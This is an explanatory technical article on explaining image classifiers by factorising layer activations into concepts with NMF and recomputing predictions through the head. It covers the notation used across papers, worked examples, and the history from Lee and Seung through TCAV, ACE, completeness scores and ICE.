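# Explaining a classifier by factorising its activations into concepts and recomputing its predictions

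## How activations are factorised and predictions recomputed

Concept-based explanation by matrix factorisation is a family of methods for finding what a trained neural network, usually an image classifier, relies on to make a prediction. The user records the numbers that one of the network's layers produces for many inputs, then looks for a small set of patterns whose sums approximate those numbers. Each pattern counts as a concept. The user can also replace the original numbers with these sums, run the remaining layers, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

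Most older explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered most but don't show what about them mattered. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". Their factorisation found two influential concepts, which they interpreted as dirt and the ski pants typical of people clearing snow from a driveway. The factorisation yields only patterns of numbers, so a person has to name each pattern by looking at the pictures in which it is strong.

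### Activations, encoder and head

A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer produces a stack of small grids, one per channel. Each cell of a grid corresponds to a patch of the picture and holds the strength of the channel's response there. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) calls these grids activation maps and calls the vector space containing a layer's outputs its latent space.

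Global average pooling replaces each grid with its average, leaving p numbers per picture, one for each channel. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-34, a widely used classifier, has 512 channels, each a 7 × 7 grid for a standard-size picture, so pooling reduces 25,088 numbers to 512.

One can cut such a network at any layer. The part up to the cut is the encoder g and the part after it is the head h, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)). Most researchers cut just before the final layer. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the usual reason: units in later layers respond to larger regions of the picture and to more abstract features. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same procedure works at any layer, and that earlier layers tend to give textures and edges, while later ones tend to give recognisable parts.

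A late cut also makes the head very simple. It is then usually a single linear map,

logits = aH + b,

where a is the row of p activations, H is a matrix with p rows and one column per class, and b is a row of constants, one per class. A logit is a raw class score, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. To get probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes. Only the differences between logits affect the result, since adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

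Researchers have tried to interpret channels one at a time. Network Dissection, described in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, takes the regions where a filter (the unit behind one channel) responds most strongly and measures their overlap with regions that people have labelled as an object, a part, a texture or a colour. This works for a channel that responds to one sort of thing, but many channels respond to more than one. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a typical layer as a large, mostly unstructured collection of neurons whose separate roles are often hard to identify, and adds that a linear transformation of the whole collection can typically recover meaningful concepts. One explanation for the difficulty is superposition, in which a neuron may contribute to several concepts at once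 (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*).

Factorisation assumes that a concept is spread over many channels, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) states explicitly. Other methods, such as Concept Relevance Propagation, assume the opposite and treat each channel as a concept of its own. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* used Concept Relevance Propagation to look for polyps and surgical instruments, and still had to go through the 9 to 12 most promising channels for each. This is weak evidence on whether concepts are spread over channels, because a shortlist doesn't show that every channel on it carries the concept.

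### The three matrices

Factorisation is used to find patterns across channels. The activations of n inputs form an n × p activation matrix A, with one row per input.

Methods differ in what they treat as an input. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) cuts each of 100 pictures into 16 patches, enlarges each patch to the size the network expects, and pools the resulting activations, giving 1,600 rows. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) skip the pooling at this stage and give every grid position its own row, so a 7 × 7 grid contributes 49 rows per picture. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues use pictures that the model assigned to the class under study, regardless of their human labels, because a set containing only correctly classified pictures could hide biases and failure cases.

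The factorisation then approximates A by a product of two much smaller matrices:

A ≈ UWᵀ

- A is n × p. Row i holds the activations of input i.
- U, the coefficient matrix, is n × r. Its entry in row i and column j is the strength of concept j in input i.
- W, the dictionary, is p × r. Column j is the direction of concept j, a pattern over all p channels.

The raised T denotes the transpose, which turns the columns of W into rows, so Wᵀ is r × p and the product is again n × p. Each input's row in A is approximately a weighted sum of the concept directions: its strength for concept 1 times direction 1, plus its strength for concept 2 times direction 2, and so on up to r.

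The user chooses the rank r, which is the number of concepts, and keeps it far below n and p. Akash and colleagues mostly use 25 concepts per class. With 1,600 rows and 512 channels, A has 819,200 entries, while U and W at rank 25 have 52,800 between them. Because they have so many fewer entries, their product UWᵀ generally only approximates A. This product is called the reconstruction, and the difference A − UWᵀ is the residual.

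The head takes p numbers and a row of U has only r, so one cannot feed the strengths to the head directly. With 512 channels and 25 concepts, for example, the multiplication by H is undefined. One first multiplies the row u by Wᵀ, which gives p numbers, and then runs the head on the result to get h(uWᵀ). *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023), a version of the method for text classifiers, likewise applies the classification layers to UWᵀ rather than U. Applying the head directly to U would run without an error only if r happened to equal p, and even then the output would be meaningless, because concept 1 has no particular connection with channel 1.

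When each grid position has its own row, the reconstruction must be pooled before it goes to a head that takes pooled activations. Pooling is just averaging, so one can average the strengths over positions before or after multiplying by Wᵀ and get the same result.

### Names that mislead

W contains the concepts, represented as patterns of activation, and U records how much of each concept an input contains. Calling U the "concept matrix" can therefore be misleading. The name "weight matrix" can also mislead, because W does not contain the network's weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts. The factorisation computes W from activations after training and does not change the network.

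The letter W adds to the confusion. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses it for the matrix of the final layer, written H above. Bhusal and colleagues need both matrices in a single argument, and write W_h for the head's. "Weight matrix" is accurate for the network in *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks*, which is built from factorisation layers and uses W as the weights of a layer. W does not have that role when the factorisation is used to explain an existing classifier.

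"Weights" can also mean the strengths. In *Probabilistic Latent Variable Models as Nonnegative Factorizations*, basis vectors are combined using mixture weights, which are the values in U. In *FFAM* (2024), which explains detectors of objects in 3D scans, the "concept weight matrix" also contains strengths. But in *Unsupervised Learning of Overlapping Image Components Using Divisive Input Modulation*, the matrix of "weight values" contains the components, so "weights" means the directions.

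"Concept row" can mean either a row of U, which describes an input by its concepts and has r entries, or a row of Wᵀ, which describes a concept by its channels and has p entries. From here on, "concept row" means a row of U, and "concept direction" means a row of Wᵀ. When a paper is unclear, the number of entries usually shows which kind of row the term refers to.

Other works assign the letters differently. Roberts et al. (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, use W for the strengths. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses U for the directions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, puts the inputs in columns and calls the strengths A. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, drop the transpose. They call U the "concept coefficients matrix" and W the "concept base matrix", but then refer to the columns of U as the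 concepts. A column of U lists how strong one concept is in each of the n inputs, but doesn't contain the activation pattern that represents the concept to the head.

| Work | Factorisation | Strengths for one input | Direction of one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, *CRAFT* | A ≈ UWᵀ | row of U | column of W |
| Fel and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach* | A ≈ UVᵀ | row of U | column of V |
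| Roberts et al. | A ≈ WVᵀ | row of W | column of V |
| Jourdan and colleagues, *TaCo* | A ≈ UW | row of U | row of W |
| *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* | Z ≈ UV | column of V | column of U |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | H ≈ WA | column of A | column of W |

*A Holistic Approach* also swaps the letters for the two halves of the network, using h for the encoder and g for the head. "Concept factorization" is already the name of a different method, used in data clustering, in which every basis vector must be a combination of the data points. *Non-negative low-rank representation based on dictionary learning for single-cell RNA-sequencing data analysis* gives its formula as X ≈ XWVᵀ.

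### Finding the factors

The standard way of choosing U and W is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which solves

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F over all U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The expression between the bars is the residual. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The two inequalities require every entry of U and W to be zero or positive, so an input cannot contain a negative amount of a concept, and one concept cannot cancel part of another. This constraint suits layers that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because their activations are already non-negative. Layers with negative activations need a modified version of the factorisation.

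This objective does not include the head, so NMF penalises an error in a channel that determines the prediction as much as an equally large error in a channel that the head does not use.

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues note that finding the best pair of factors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. The problem is also not convex in U and W together, but it is convex in each factor when the other is fixed. Solvers therefore alternate between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed until the error stops falling. They end in a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one, and quite different factors may fit equally well.

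Once the dictionary exists, a new input needs only a concept row. Finding it is a non-negative least squares (NNLS) problem:

minimise ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖² over all u ≥ 0.

Fitting a new picture means solving for only the r entries of u while the dictionary W stays fixed, so concept 3 is the same direction for the new picture as for the old ones. Akash and colleagues start from a quick formula, u = ReLU(aW(WᵀW)⁻¹), which is the ordinary least-squares solution with negative entries set to zero. They can then refine u in small steps that reduce the error, again zeroing negative entries after each step.

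### A worked example

In this example, a layer has three channels, the dictionary has two concepts, and the head has two classes, A and B. The two columns of W are the concept directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which both have a nonzero entry in channel 3. A new input has the activation a = (1.9, 0.9, 1.7).

To find its concept row, multiply a by each direction, channel by channel, and add up. This gives aW = (5.5, 3.5). These are not yet the strengths, because the directions overlap in channel 3 and each total includes some of the other concept. The matrix WᵀW, with rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), records the overlap in its off-diagonal ones. Multiplying by its inverse removes it:

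- strength of concept 1: (5 × 5.5 − 3.5) / 24 = 1
- strength of concept 2: (5 × 3.5 − 5.5) / 24 = 0.5

Neither number is negative, so u = (1, 0.5) is the exact NNLS solution. But for the activation (2, 0, 0.5), the same formula gives about 0.917 and −0.083, and setting the negative entry to zero leaves (0.917, 0). The true optimum is (0.9, 0), because the best amount of concept 1 changes slightly once concept 2 is removed. Refinement would correct this error.

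The reconstruction of a is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 2, 1) = (2, 1, 1.5). Subtracting this from a gives the residual, (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The residual's length is 0.245, about 9% of a's length of 2.70.

Suppose the logit of class A equals channel 1 and the logit of class B equals channel 3. Then the columns of H are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and b is zero.

| | Channels | Logit A | Logit B | Probability of A |
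|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1.9, 0.9, 1.7) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 55% |
| Reconstruction | (2, 1, 1.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |

The classifier predicts class A both before and after reconstruction. Class B's logit after reconstruction is 1.5, of which the first concept contributes 1 and the second 0.5. Channel 3 alone doesn't show this split. A linear head makes it possible to divide every logit among the concepts in the same way.

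The fidelity of the reconstruction is how closely the recomputed predictions match the original ones, and it depends on how they are compared. Akash and colleagues count how often the top class stays the same, and the example scores perfectly by that measure. But the lead of class A over class B has grown from 0.2 to 0.5. The residual, whose length is nine per cent of the activation's, was negative in the channel that feeds A and positive in the channel that feeds B, so leaving it out raised A's logit and lowered B's.

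## From parts-based factorisation to concepts in network layers, 1999 to 2019

Researchers factorised pictures long before they factorised network layers. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, Lee and Seung (1999) worked with 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. In the layout A ≈ UWᵀ, A has 2,429 rows, one per photograph, and 361 columns, one per pixel. They chose rank 49, so W has 49 columns. Each column has an entry for every pixel, so it is also a 19 × 19 picture.

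They compared NMF with two older methods at the same rank. Vector quantisation represents each face by a single pattern from the dictionary, and its patterns were typical whole faces. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the r perpendicular directions that minimise squared error, with no restriction on signs. Its patterns also covered the whole face, and some looked like distorted faces. The NMF patterns were mouths, noses and other parts, in several versions and positions.

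PCA can add a whole-face pattern and then subtract whatever doesn't fit, so a single pattern need not look like anything recognisable. NMF doesn't allow subtraction, so a whole-face pattern with an open mouth would worsen the fit to every face with a closed mouth. An NMF pattern is therefore useful for many faces only if its large entries cover pixels that tend to be active together and its other entries are near zero, which is roughly what a part is.

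Lee and Seung also factorised word counts from encyclopedia articles, at rank 200. The word "lead" appeared in one pattern with "metal" and "copper", and in another with "person" and "law". But they warned that success with faces and topics did not mean that NMF would find parts in any collection, such as objects seen from very different viewpoints, and they did not claim that non-negativity was sufficient by itself. (The faces were small and all of one kind, which must have helped.)

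A year later, Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple way of computing the factors. For the squared error, the update of U is

U_ij ← U_ij × (AW)_ij / (UWᵀW)_ij.

The numerator measures how strongly the data match direction j, and the denominator measures the same for the current reconstruction. When the reconstruction's match is weaker than the data's, the ratio exceeds 1 and the strength grows. The strength can't turn negative, because every number in the ratio is non-negative. The update for W has the same form.

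### Heatmaps from a factorised layer

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to a trained classifier's activations instead of pixels. They wanted to find regions that match across a set of pictures, such as the heads of all the elephants. With ten pictures and a layer of 512 channels, each a 7 × 7 grid, the procedure runs as follows:

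1. Run the pictures through the encoder and record the layer's output.
2. Flatten the grids to one row per position, which gives A 490 rows and 512 columns.
3. Factorise A at a small rank.
4. Take one concept's column of U, cut it into ten runs of 49 numbers, and fold each run back into a 7 × 7 grid.
5. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and lay it over the picture as a heatmap.

The order of the rows does not affect the fit, so step 3 does not favour neighbouring positions. If a heatmap marks one connected region, that spatial structure was already present in the activations.

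Collins and colleagues first tried this on iCoseg, a collection of image sets that each show one subject, using the last convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19. For a set of gymnasts, the factorisation marked most of the body at rank 1. It separated the midsection from the limbs at rank 2, drew a finer distinction between arms and legs at rank 3, and added the beam at rank 4. They took this as a sign that concepts form a hierarchy in the layer.

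They then measured how well the rank-1 heatmap outlined the whole object, using intersection over union. This is the number of pixels inside both the predicted and the true outline, divided by the number inside either. The table gives the score in per cent, with and without a refinement step that fits the coarse heatmap to the edges in the picture.

| Picture set | Heatmap | Refined heatmap | Best earlier method compared |
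|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |
| Gymnastics | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |

Collins and colleagues call these results comparable with those of specialised methods, which is fair for the elephants and the pyramids, but the results for the other three sets are far behind. Part of the gap may come from how they turned heatmaps into outlines. They kept the strongest quarter of all pixels in a set, so an object that fills half of every picture could score at most 50.

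On PASCAL VOC 2007, a harder collection with 20 kinds of object, the task was to draw a box around the object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded 50%. The heatmaps gave a correct box for 42.9% of pictures on average, or 43.5% after refinement, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. Results ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs.

Factorisation at rank 3 also produced usable parts. The overlap for cow heads was 40.5%, close to the 41.6% of a method trained on labelled parts, but for horse heads it was 28.9%, compared with that method's 47.2%. Collins and colleagues named the concepts by looking at the heatmaps of only five of about 140 pictures.

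None of these steps uses the classifier's head. One advantage is that the heatmaps can mark pyramids even though the classifier has no pyramid class. But a clean heatmap of an elephant's torso does not show whether the classifier relies on the torso to recognise elephants.

Olah and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, did connect the factors with class scores. They applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one picture at a time. To estimate a concept's effect on a logit, they multiplied the concept's share of each activation by the gradient (the rate at which the logit rises with that activation) and added up the products. This is exact for a linear head and splits the logit as in the worked example above. It is only an approximation when more layers follow, and Olah and colleagues thought no existing way of assigning credit was quite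 right.

They preferred NMF because, in their experience, its groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than those of an unconstrained factorisation, although they reported no measurement of this. The drawback was that NMF's groups represent the activations less efficiently. They also pointed out that one could factorise the gradients or the estimated effects, instead of the activations, to explain what changes the output. The main restriction was that every picture needed its own factorisation. Concept 3 in one picture had no connection with concept 3 in the next, so the concepts could not describe a class.

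### Testing concepts against class scores

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which starts with a concept that a person has in mind. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Like a column of W, it is a direction in activation space, but it is learned from labelled examples.

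The next step measures how the logit of class k changes when the activation a = g(x) moves a tiny distance along v:

S_k(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(a + εv) − h_k(a)] / ε = ∇h_k(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures of class k for which this directional derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for 90% of zebra pictures.

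The TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative, so a barely positive effect counts as much as a large one. With a linear head, the gradient for a class is the same column of H for every picture, so all the derivatives for that class are equal and the score can only be 0 or 1.

A random set of pictures also yields a vector, which may score highly. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious result in which dots appeared to matter for classifying zebras.

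They also tested TCAV where the right answer was approximately known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, each with a different rate of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. Fifty people shown heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV when there are two known candidate concepts, but weaker evidence for its use on ordinary classifiers, for which nobody has a list of candidates.

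TCAV can test a concept only after someone has thought of it and found examples of it, so a feature that nobody suspects goes undetected.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) tried to remove this limit by cutting the examples out of the class's own pictures. Its method, ACE, takes 50 pictures of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects, parts and textures. It pads each segment with grey and passes it through the network as if it were a picture. It then groups the resulting activations into 25 clusters using k-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that come from only a few pictures. The remaining clusters serve as the example sets for TCAV.

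People found the clusters coherent. About 30 participants saw six segments, one of which came from a different concept, and picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Naming the concepts was harder. On average, 56% of participants chose the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it.

ACE also found a concept that a TCAV user might not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. In another experiment, they scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, although the segments were not sensibly arranged. Random guessing among the network's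 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

These tests show that the top concepts can be enough for some classes, but they work by changing pictures. They don't show how much of an ordinary picture's activation the concepts account for, and ACE provides no way to measure this. Three segmentations of 50 pictures produce about 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000, discarding at least 86% of them. For each segment it keeps, the explanation records the cluster but not the distance from the cluster's centre. This record isn't enough to rebuild the layer's activation and run the head on it. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore describe ACE as a one-way explainer.

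### The completeness score

With both methods, ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most predictions unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much of the classifier's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone.

They begin with a set of concept directions of length 1. At each position in a picture, the score of a concept is the inner product of its direction with the activation, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. After rescaling, the scores for all positions form one long vector v(x). A trained function ψ maps this vector back into the layer, and the original head turns the result into a prediction. (Yeh and colleagues call the trained function g, the letter used above for the encoder.) The completeness score is

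η = (max_ψ P[y = argmax h(ψ(v(x)))] − c₀) / (P[y = argmax h(g(x))] − c₀),

where y is the true label and c₀ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover the classifier's full accuracy. Suppose there are 50 classes, so that guessing is right 2% of the time, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. If predictions from the concepts are right 79% of the time, η = 77/88 = 0.875.

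An example in the paper shows why concepts must be scored as a set. The inputs are m independent coin flips, and the output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so m − 1 concepts have completeness 0 and all m have completeness 1. A derivative taken for one concept at a time could miss this kind of dependence.

Yeh and colleagues found concepts by training the directions and ψ together to predict the correct label. They added a term that draws each direction towards the image patches nearest to it and pushes different directions apart. In a test on artificial pictures with 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels, participants identified all five from the concepts found this way, compared with averages of three for ACE and 3.9 for PCA. This favours the new method, but the test used simple shapes and eight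 participants per method.

For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues divided this score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. Each concept's share is the average amount it adds to completeness, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. They also appended phrases typical of each concept to reviews. Phrases from the most directly negative concept lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and those from the most positive one raised it to 0.678. The phrases included "wasting my time", which would presumably lower the prediction of any working review classifier, no matter how the phrase was found.

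*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* suggests using the score with hand-labelled concepts too, and looking for further concepts to label if it is low. A high score is harder to interpret because ψ, which in the experiments was a small neural network with 500 hidden units trained on the correct labels, can do the classifying itself. It can predict the class from the concept scores in any way that fits the labels, then output an activation pattern that the head assigns to that class. It needs only one such pattern per class.

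Yeh and colleagues kept the head fixed so that the score would reflect the network's structure and parameters. But if ψ can be any function, the head no longer affects the numerator, which becomes the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the concept scores. The fixed head matters only to the extent that ψ is too small or too poorly trained to reach that accuracy.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a formula that makes the point for the simplest case, with one concept c and a model output f(x) that are each either +1 or −1. The part of the completeness score that depends on the concept equals

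½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ), with ℓ = +1 or −1.

The formula measures only the statistical association between the concept and the output. If a classifier recognises boats by their hulls, and nearly all the boats in its pictures are on water, then water predicts the output well and gets a high score, even if the head does not use the water direction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports the same concern about probes, which are classifiers trained on a layer's activations to detect a property. A probe may succeed through a correlation that the network does not use.

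A smaller problem is that the completeness score measures accuracy against the true labels, not agreement with the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier and the recomputed version are each right on 90% of pictures, η is 1, but they could disagree on up to 20% of pictures.

Multiplying a concept row by Wᵀ prevents the shortcut through ψ, because each concept can contribute to the layer's activations only along its own direction and in proportion to its strength. If a linear head is insensitive to the water direction, water adds nothing to the recomputed logits, even if the presence of water predicts boats well.

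## Recomputing predictions from concepts, 2020 to 2021

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain a class in concepts, as ACE does, while keeping enough information to rebuild the layer's activations. They posted their method in June 2020 as *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors*, then renamed it Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) and published it in 2021 at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. ICE gets from concepts back to the layer by multiplying by Wᵀ, whereas the completeness score needs a trained function.

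The term "invertible" is slightly inaccurate. A true inverse would return the original activations, whereas NMF returns a reconstruction that lacks the residual. But one can still feed this reconstruction into the classifier's head and measure how much of a prediction the concepts don't account for.

### The procedure

The user chooses a layer, a class and a number of concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, restate ICE for the layer just before global average pooling. In the classifier ResNet-50, that layer has 2,048 channels, each a 7 × 7 grid for a standard-size picture. With 100 pictures of zebras, the procedure is as follows:

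1. Run the pictures through the encoder and record the layer's output before pooling.
2. Give each grid position its own row. A then has 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Factorise A with NMF and keep the dictionary W.
4. For a new picture, find the best non-negative concept row at each of its 49 positions while W stays fixed.
5. Multiply the 49 concept rows by Wᵀ, run the head on the result, and compare the output with the original prediction.

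Each concept now has a 7 × 7 map of strengths for every picture. When enlarged, the map shows where the concept appears in the picture, as in the work of Collins and colleagues. The map's average measures how much of the concept the whole picture contains, and ICE uses these averages to select the example pictures from which people interpret the concept. Pooling before the factorisation would lose the maps, and Schwalbe notes that locating a concept from picture-level information alone is hard.

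The dictionary describes only the class it came from, so the zebra dictionary will probably fit a photograph of a lorry poorly.

Zhang and colleagues call the concept directions non-negative concept activation vectors, after the vectors in TCAV. They write the factorisation as V = SP + U, where S contains the strengths, P the directions and U the residual. Kůr and colleagues use U for the directions instead.

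| Quantity | A ≈ UWᵀ | Zhang and colleagues | Kůr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | A | V | Z |
| Strengths | U | S | Hᵀ |
| Directions, one per row | Wᵀ | P | U |
| Residual | A − UWᵀ | U | Z − HᵀU |

Kůr and colleagues also swap the letters of the encoder and the head, as *A Holistic Approach* does.

### Splitting a logit into concepts, residual and bias

When the head consists of average pooling and a linear layer, each logit splits exactly into one amount per concept, one for the residual and one for the bias. Let E = A − UWᵀ be the residual. At position s of a picture, the activation is

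a_s = u_sWᵀ + e_s,

where u_s is the concept row for that position and e_s is the corresponding row of E. Pooling averages over positions, and Wᵀ is the same at each one, so

ā = ūWᵀ + ē,

where the bars denote averages. The linear layer multiplies by H and adds b:

logits = āH + b = ū(WᵀH) + ēH + b.

The matrix WᵀH has one row per concept and one column per class. Its entry in row j and column k is the inner product of direction j with the head's weights for class k, and gives the amount that one unit of concept j adds to the logit of class k. No picture appears in it, so a concept has the same weight for a class in every picture. Only its strength varies. Multiplying the pooled strength by the weight gives the concept's contribution,

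contribution of concept j to class k = ū_j (WᵀH)_jk.

The weights explain the class as a whole (a global explanation), while the contributions explain one picture (a local explanation). According to Kůr and colleagues, ICE displays the strength (there called a similarity score), the weight and the contribution together.

In the worked example above, the two concept directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), the logit of class A equals channel 1, and the logit of class B equals channel 3. Each unit of direction 1 therefore adds 2 to the logit of class A and 1 to the logit of class B, and each unit of direction 2 adds 0 and 1. The concept row is (1, 0.5) and the residual is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The example has a single activation, which one can treat as a picture with one position.

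| | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Concept 2 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Residual | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The concepts give class A a lead of 0.5, which the residual reduces to 0.2. An explanation that omitted the residual would overstate A's lead.

The totals match the original logits, as they would with any dictionary, even a random one, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The match is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. The concepts are better supported when the residual term is small compared with the differences between logits that decide the prediction.

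All the strengths and directions are non-negative, but the head's weights can have either sign. The entries of WᵀH can therefore be negative, so a concept can lower a class's logit. NMF prevents concepts from cancelling each other in the layer's activations, but their contributions to a logit can still cancel.

A weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling direction 1 to (4, 0, 2) and halving its strength to 0.5 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the weight for class A from 2 to 4. The contribution stays at 2. Weights are therefore comparable between concepts only after the directions are given the same length or the strengths the same typical size.

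A large contribution to one logit may also have no effect on the prediction, because the prediction depends only on the differences between logits. In the example, concept 1 adds 1 to the logit of class B but 2 to that of class A, so its presence favours A.

The split applies to logits but not to probabilities, because softmax isn't linear. Each unit of a concept changes a logit by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting logits. Removing concept 2 from the reconstruction lowers the logit of B by 0.5 and raises the probability of A from 62% to 73%. If A's logit were already 5 higher than B's, the same removal would raise A's probability only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

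### Pooling before or after the fit

The pooled concept row ū is the average of the rows found at each position. An alternative is to pool the activation first and then solve for a single concept row, which takes one calculation instead of 49. The two methods give the same result if the least-squares strengths are all non-negative without correction, but otherwise they can differ.

Suppose a picture has two positions, with activations (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5), and the dictionary is the one in the example. The best non-negative concept rows are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), which average to (0.45, 0.45). The pooled activation is (1, 1, 0.5), and fitting it directly gives about (0.417, 0.417). With the same classifier, picture and dictionary, concept 1 therefore contributes 0.90 to logit A when each position is fitted separately and 0.83 when the pooled activation is fitted. Both splits add up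 to the original logit of 1 because the residual makes up the difference. Fitting position by position also has the advantage that the pooled strengths match the heatmaps.

### Passing one concept through the head

One can also pass a single concept direction through the head, as if it were the activation of a picture that contained one unit of this concept and nothing else. With a linear head, the output for direction j is

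h(w_j) = w_jH + b,

which is row j of WᵀH plus the bias. To get the concept's weight, one has to subtract b, the head's output when every activation is zero.

Suppose the head in the example had a bias of (1, 0). Passing direction 1 through it would give (3, 1), and passing direction 2 would give (1, 1). The 1 for class A in the second result comes entirely from the bias, because direction 2 has a zero in channel 1, the only channel that contributes to A. Concept 2 would therefore appear to support A and B equally when it supports only B.

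The error grows when one adds up the outputs of several concepts. Concept 1 at strength 1 gives class A an output of 3, and concept 2 at strength 0.5 gives it an output of 1. These outputs sum to 4, but the reconstruction containing both concepts has a logit of 3. The sum is too high because it counts the bias twice, and with 25 concepts it would count the bias 25 times. Kůr and colleagues therefore subtract the head's output at zero from each concept's output and add it back once at the end.

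An activation rebuilt from a single concept doesn't correspond to any real image. A layer's activation normally contains many concepts at once, and the classifier may never have received one alone during training. This is harmless with a linear head, because a concept adds the same amount to the class score whatever else is present.

### Heads that are not linear

If one cuts the network earlier, several layers with ReLUs follow, and the effect of a concept depends on the rest of the activation. WᵀH no longer exists, because no single matrix H describes the head. Zhang and colleagues then use an averaged derivative as the weight. For concept j and class k it is

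average over pictures of ∇h_k(a) · w_j.

This is TCAV's derivative, taken along a learned direction, and ICE keeps both its size and its sign. The average equals the entry of WᵀH when the head is linear, but can hide large differences otherwise.

For example, suppose the dictionary and the concept row stay the same, but the head changes so that the logit of class B is the larger of 0 and channel 3 minus 1. The derivative along direction 1 is then 1 in pictures where channel 3 is above 1, and 0 in pictures where it is below 1. If half the pictures are of each kind, the averaged weight is 0.5, which is wrong for every picture.

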